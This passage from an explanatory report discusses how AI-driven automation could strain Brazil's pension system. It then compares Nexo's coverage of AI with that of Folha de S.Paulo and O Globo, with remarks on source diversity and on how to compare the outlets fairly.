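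The consequences extend to pensions, which Cedes, the Chamber's centre for strategic studies, discusses in *Inteligência artificial, automação do trabalho, empregabilidade e previdência social*. Brazil's main public pension system uses contributions from current workers and their employers to pay current pensioners. If young people moved from formal jobs to informal ones, the system would lose income immediately, but they would still need support in old age. Higher wages among the remaining employees could replace some of the money. Congress could also raise taxes on company profits or consumption, which would spread the cost beyond payrolls.

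### Comparing Nexo with Folha and O Globo

Folha de S.Paulo and O Globo, two of Brazil's largest newspapers, are a natural comparison for Nexo. In *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial*, Essenfelder and Ranieri examine more broadly how journalists in Brazil cover AI, as part of a research project on AI governance in Brazil and Portugal. The journal received their paper in June 2025, so the coverage they studied almost certainly predates the Chamber's postponed votes of 2026.

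Reporters especially need a range of sources when they cover AI's effects on work, because an AI company, an employer, a union and an unemployed graduate may describe the same software very differently, and each knows something the others do not. A reporter who quotes only the company will probably repeat its productivity claims, and one who relies on a union may mention every dismissal but ignore customers who get a cheaper service.

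Nexo's focus on background does not by itself show that it covers AI more broadly than the dailies do. Daily newspapers publish many short reports on product launches and company results, which will look superficial beside any long explainer. A fair comparison would match Nexo's explainers with background articles in Folha and O Globo on the same event, then record whom each article quotes and which risks it discusses. It would also treat Nexo's policy essays separately, since each is one researcher's argument.
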